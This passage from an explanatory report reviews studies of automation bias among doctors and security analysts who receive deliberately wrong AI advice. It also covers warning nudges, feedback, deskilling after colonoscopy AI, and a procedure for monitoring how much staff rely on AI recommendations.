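Researchers can test for over-reliance directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, the trial that Bihorac describes. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave half of the doctors error-free recommendations and put errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half.

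| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages understate the drop on the three altered cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, doctors who had flawed advice available got about 62% of the altered cases right. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the drop among those who did was probably larger.

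But not all of this drop is over-reliance. The comparison group had correct advice on the same three cases, which may have helped them. If doctors without AI would have got 75% of those cases right, about 15 points of the drop would come from not having good advice and 13 from following bad advice. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't separate these two effects. It also had no group of untrained doctors, so the training may have helped even though the trained doctors still made errors.

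*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice from their patients' recoveries that an AI was wrong. Across two experiments, 223 doctors each decided whether to give a new drug to 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as much less sensitive, but the drug had the same effect on both groups. The doctors saw whether each patient recovered, and at the end they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

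| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Treated: "high" and "low" sensitivity | 89% and 56% | 78% and 37% |
| Average rating: "high" and "low" sensitivity | 69.5 and 51.0 | 67.6 and 47.2 |

In both experiments, doctors treated patients in the "high" group more often and thought the drug worked better in that group. In the first, many patients in the "low" group therefore missed a drug that would have helped them. In the second, the doctors also failed to notice that the drug did nothing.

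The first experiment also shows how an AI's mistake can create evidence that seems to confirm it. Because doctors treated more of the "high" group, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the "low" group. A hospital that compared only these two figures would conclude the AI was right. To detect the mistake, it would need to compare only the treated patients in each group, who had the same chance of recovery.

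The doctors' trust in the classification was partly reasonable. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, chance alone could easily make the two recovery rates differ by 15 percentage points. Nobody had told the doctors how accurate the AI was, and they may have assumed that someone had validated it. Their trust is harder to excuse in the second experiment, because 60 patients are usually enough to tell a useless drug from one that raises the recovery rate by 50 percentage points.

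Vinas and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and relied on them to report truthfully that they were doctors. The doctors had no medical history to consult and no previous experience of the disease. Experiments like this can show that a wrong classification causes worse decisions, because nothing else differs between the two groups of patients, but they can't show how often this would happen in a particular hospital.

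Planted errors are also usually more common than real ones. Doctors may become suspicious of an AI if they find mistakes in half of its recommendations, but stop checking if they find only one in 50. In Microsoft's phishing trial, only two of the AI's 25 verdicts were wrong, and analysts missed nearly half of the attacks that it had wrongly cleared. But a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order another test, which may prevent some of the errors seen in experiments.

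### A warning beside doubtful advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) next tested whether a behavioural nudge, a small change to what doctors see, could reduce over-reliance. They randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to see ChatGPT's recommendations with or without the nudge. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors.

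Doctors in the nudge group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets at the top of the panel. Below it they saw a confidence rating for that particular recommendation, with a coloured light. The rating was the average of three language models' confidence in the recommendation. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences gives the rules for the colours:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
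- Orange meant that it was above ChatGPT's usual accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident. Even then, the screen carried a standard safety warning.

The nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This result combines the cases with correct advice and those with errors, so it does not show whether the nudge also led doctors to reject more correct advice.

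That could decide whether the nudge is worth using. If the nudge had no effect when the advice was correct, it raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. In a hospital where 10% of recommendations are wrong, it would then raise the average score by about 1.5 points. But if it lowered scores by 5 points when the advice was correct, it must have raised them by about 20 points when the advice was wrong. In the same hospital, it would then lower the average by about 2.5 points (0.1 × 20.2 − 0.9 × 5).

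The lights may also work less well on mistakes that an AI makes on its own. The researchers planted the errors, and such errors may be easy for other language models to detect. When ChatGPT makes a mistake, the other models may make the same one and rate it highly. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model behind the recommendations. Before using such a display, a hospital should test it on real errors from its own records.

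### Training and feedback

Ideally, training would lead people to accept more correct advice and less wrong advice, but there is little evidence of training that does both. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants. In one, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people better at judging their own performance, but their performance stayed about the same. In a study of judgements about art, people who coped better with misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. They may have been resisting the AI in general.

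Liu also cites two experiments on the design of advice. In one, making automation more transparent helped people use it more accurately, while feedback intended to calibrate their trust added little. In the other, wrong advice misled people less often when they had asked for advice than when it appeared without their asking.

Telling people whether the AI was right seems more promising. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions with a chatbot, on subjects such as physics and probability. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong one with others. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people.

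| | Chatbot with a record of right answers | Chatbot with a record of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People could tell a reliable chatbot from one that was always wrong only when they got feedback. The feedback taught them which chatbot to trust, but not how to recognise a bad argument. A chatbot that had given four correct answers could still talk people out of a right answer. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only for people who were very confident initially. Similarly, staff who use an AI that is right 95% of the time may learn to trust it without getting better at catching its errors.

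The kind of feedback probably matters too. Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer, whereas Vinas's doctors had to work out that the AI was wrong by comparing recovery rates. A department should therefore tell its staff which recommendations turned out to be wrong, grouped by type of case. A doctor who learns that a fracture tool often misses breaks in small children knows when to look again, which she couldn't work out from an overall accuracy of 93%.

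### Testing skills without the AI

Staff who rely heavily on an AI may also do worse when it is unavailable. The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI for finding polyps, which they then used on some days and not on others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

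Other things changed during those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which could greatly affect how much they find. But the later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so one might have expected the detection rate to rise.

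Even when doctors used the AI, detection was 25.3%, lower than before the AI was introduced. The AI may have made up for only about half of the skill that doctors had lost by using it. Alternatively, a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection both with and without the AI, in which case the doctors may have lost little or no skill.

In a larger Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They found no loss in the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

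| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed clearly better or worse without AI than at the start. The less experienced group had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six endoscopists, found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies.

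The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. A hospital worried about a sudden breakdown of its AI should pay more attention to the Polish study, because its staff would be in the same position as those doctors. It can check for lost skill by scheduling some sessions without AI and comparing detection rates with those from before the AI was introduced, keeping the patient mix and workload as similar as possible.

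### A monitoring procedure

A hospital department or security team can use the following procedure to check for both under-reliance and over-reliance:

1. Log first and final decisions on a sample of cases. For perhaps one case in 20, the software asks for an opinion before it shows the AI's advice. It should also ask people why they changed their minds. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.
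2. Follow up rejected warnings. Someone checks weeks or months later whether the patient had the disease or the alert was a real intrusion.
3. Seed known cases. The team mixes in old cases with confirmed answers, including some that the AI got wrong. Staff should know that this happens but not which cases are seeded. The software must identify a seeded case before anyone acts on it, so that it can't affect a patient or shut down a server.
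4. Audit cases that the AI cleared. An experienced colleague reviews a random sample without seeing the AI's verdict.
5. Report the results by seniority and type of case. If a group is small, the team should combine several months before drawing conclusions about it.
6. Repeat the checks after every update to the model or change to its thresholds. In a chess experiment that Liu reanalysed, people's performance fell sharply when the AI's advice became worse, and recovered only partly over the next ten trials.

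The team has to seed errors because ordinary work produces too few useful ones. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and staff are initially right in 60% of those. Then only three cases in 100 test whether someone gives up a right answer for a wrong one, and the team would have to log about 3,300 cases to collect 100 tests. It could collect the same number from about 170 seeded errors.

Liu compares the share of first decisions that were right with the share of final decisions that were right in cases where the AI was wrong. If 60% were right at first and 45% at the end, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. The team should report the same comparison for cases where the AI was right, since staff could avoid this loss just by ignoring all advice.

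An audit of cleared cases needs to be large enough to detect the error rate that matters. If a review of 300 cleared cases finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. A sample of that size may be enough for some security alerts, but it is too small for breast screening, where far fewer than 1% of cleared scans contain cancer. A screening programme would need to trace cancers diagnosed later and check what the AI had concluded about the earlier scans.

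### A stable acceptance rate

Suppose a security team's software makes 1,000 recommendations a month, and the supplier updates it in June. The manager's dashboard shows only the first row of this invented table:

| | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Recommendations that were correct | 950 (95%) | 850 (85%) |
| Correct recommendations accepted | 780 of 950 (82%) | 710 of 850 (84%) |
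| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 of 50 (40%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

The acceptance rate hasn't changed, but analysts now accept more than four times as many wrong recommendations. If they had accepted correct and wrong advice at their respective May rates, the overall rate would have fallen to about 76%. A steady acceptance rate can therefore be a sign of over-reliance when an AI gets worse.

In practice, the team wouldn't know the right answer to all 1,000 cases. A random audit of 200 cases a month would find about ten wrong recommendations in May and 30 in July, enough to show that the software had become less accurate. Analysts would have accepted about four of the ten and 18 of the 30, too few to conclude that they had become worse at catching errors. If they accepted 40 of 100 seeded errors before the update and 60 of 100 similar ones afterwards, the evidence would be much stronger.

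The manager could then break the results down by type of alert to decide what to do. Suppose the software is still correct on 95% of 800 ordinary alerts, but its accuracy on 200 alerts about cloud logins has fallen from 95% to 45%. That fall accounts for all 100 extra errors. The manager could switch off the advice on cloud logins until the supplier fixes it. If she instead told analysts to trust the software less in general, they might reject more of its 760 correct recommendations about the other alerts.
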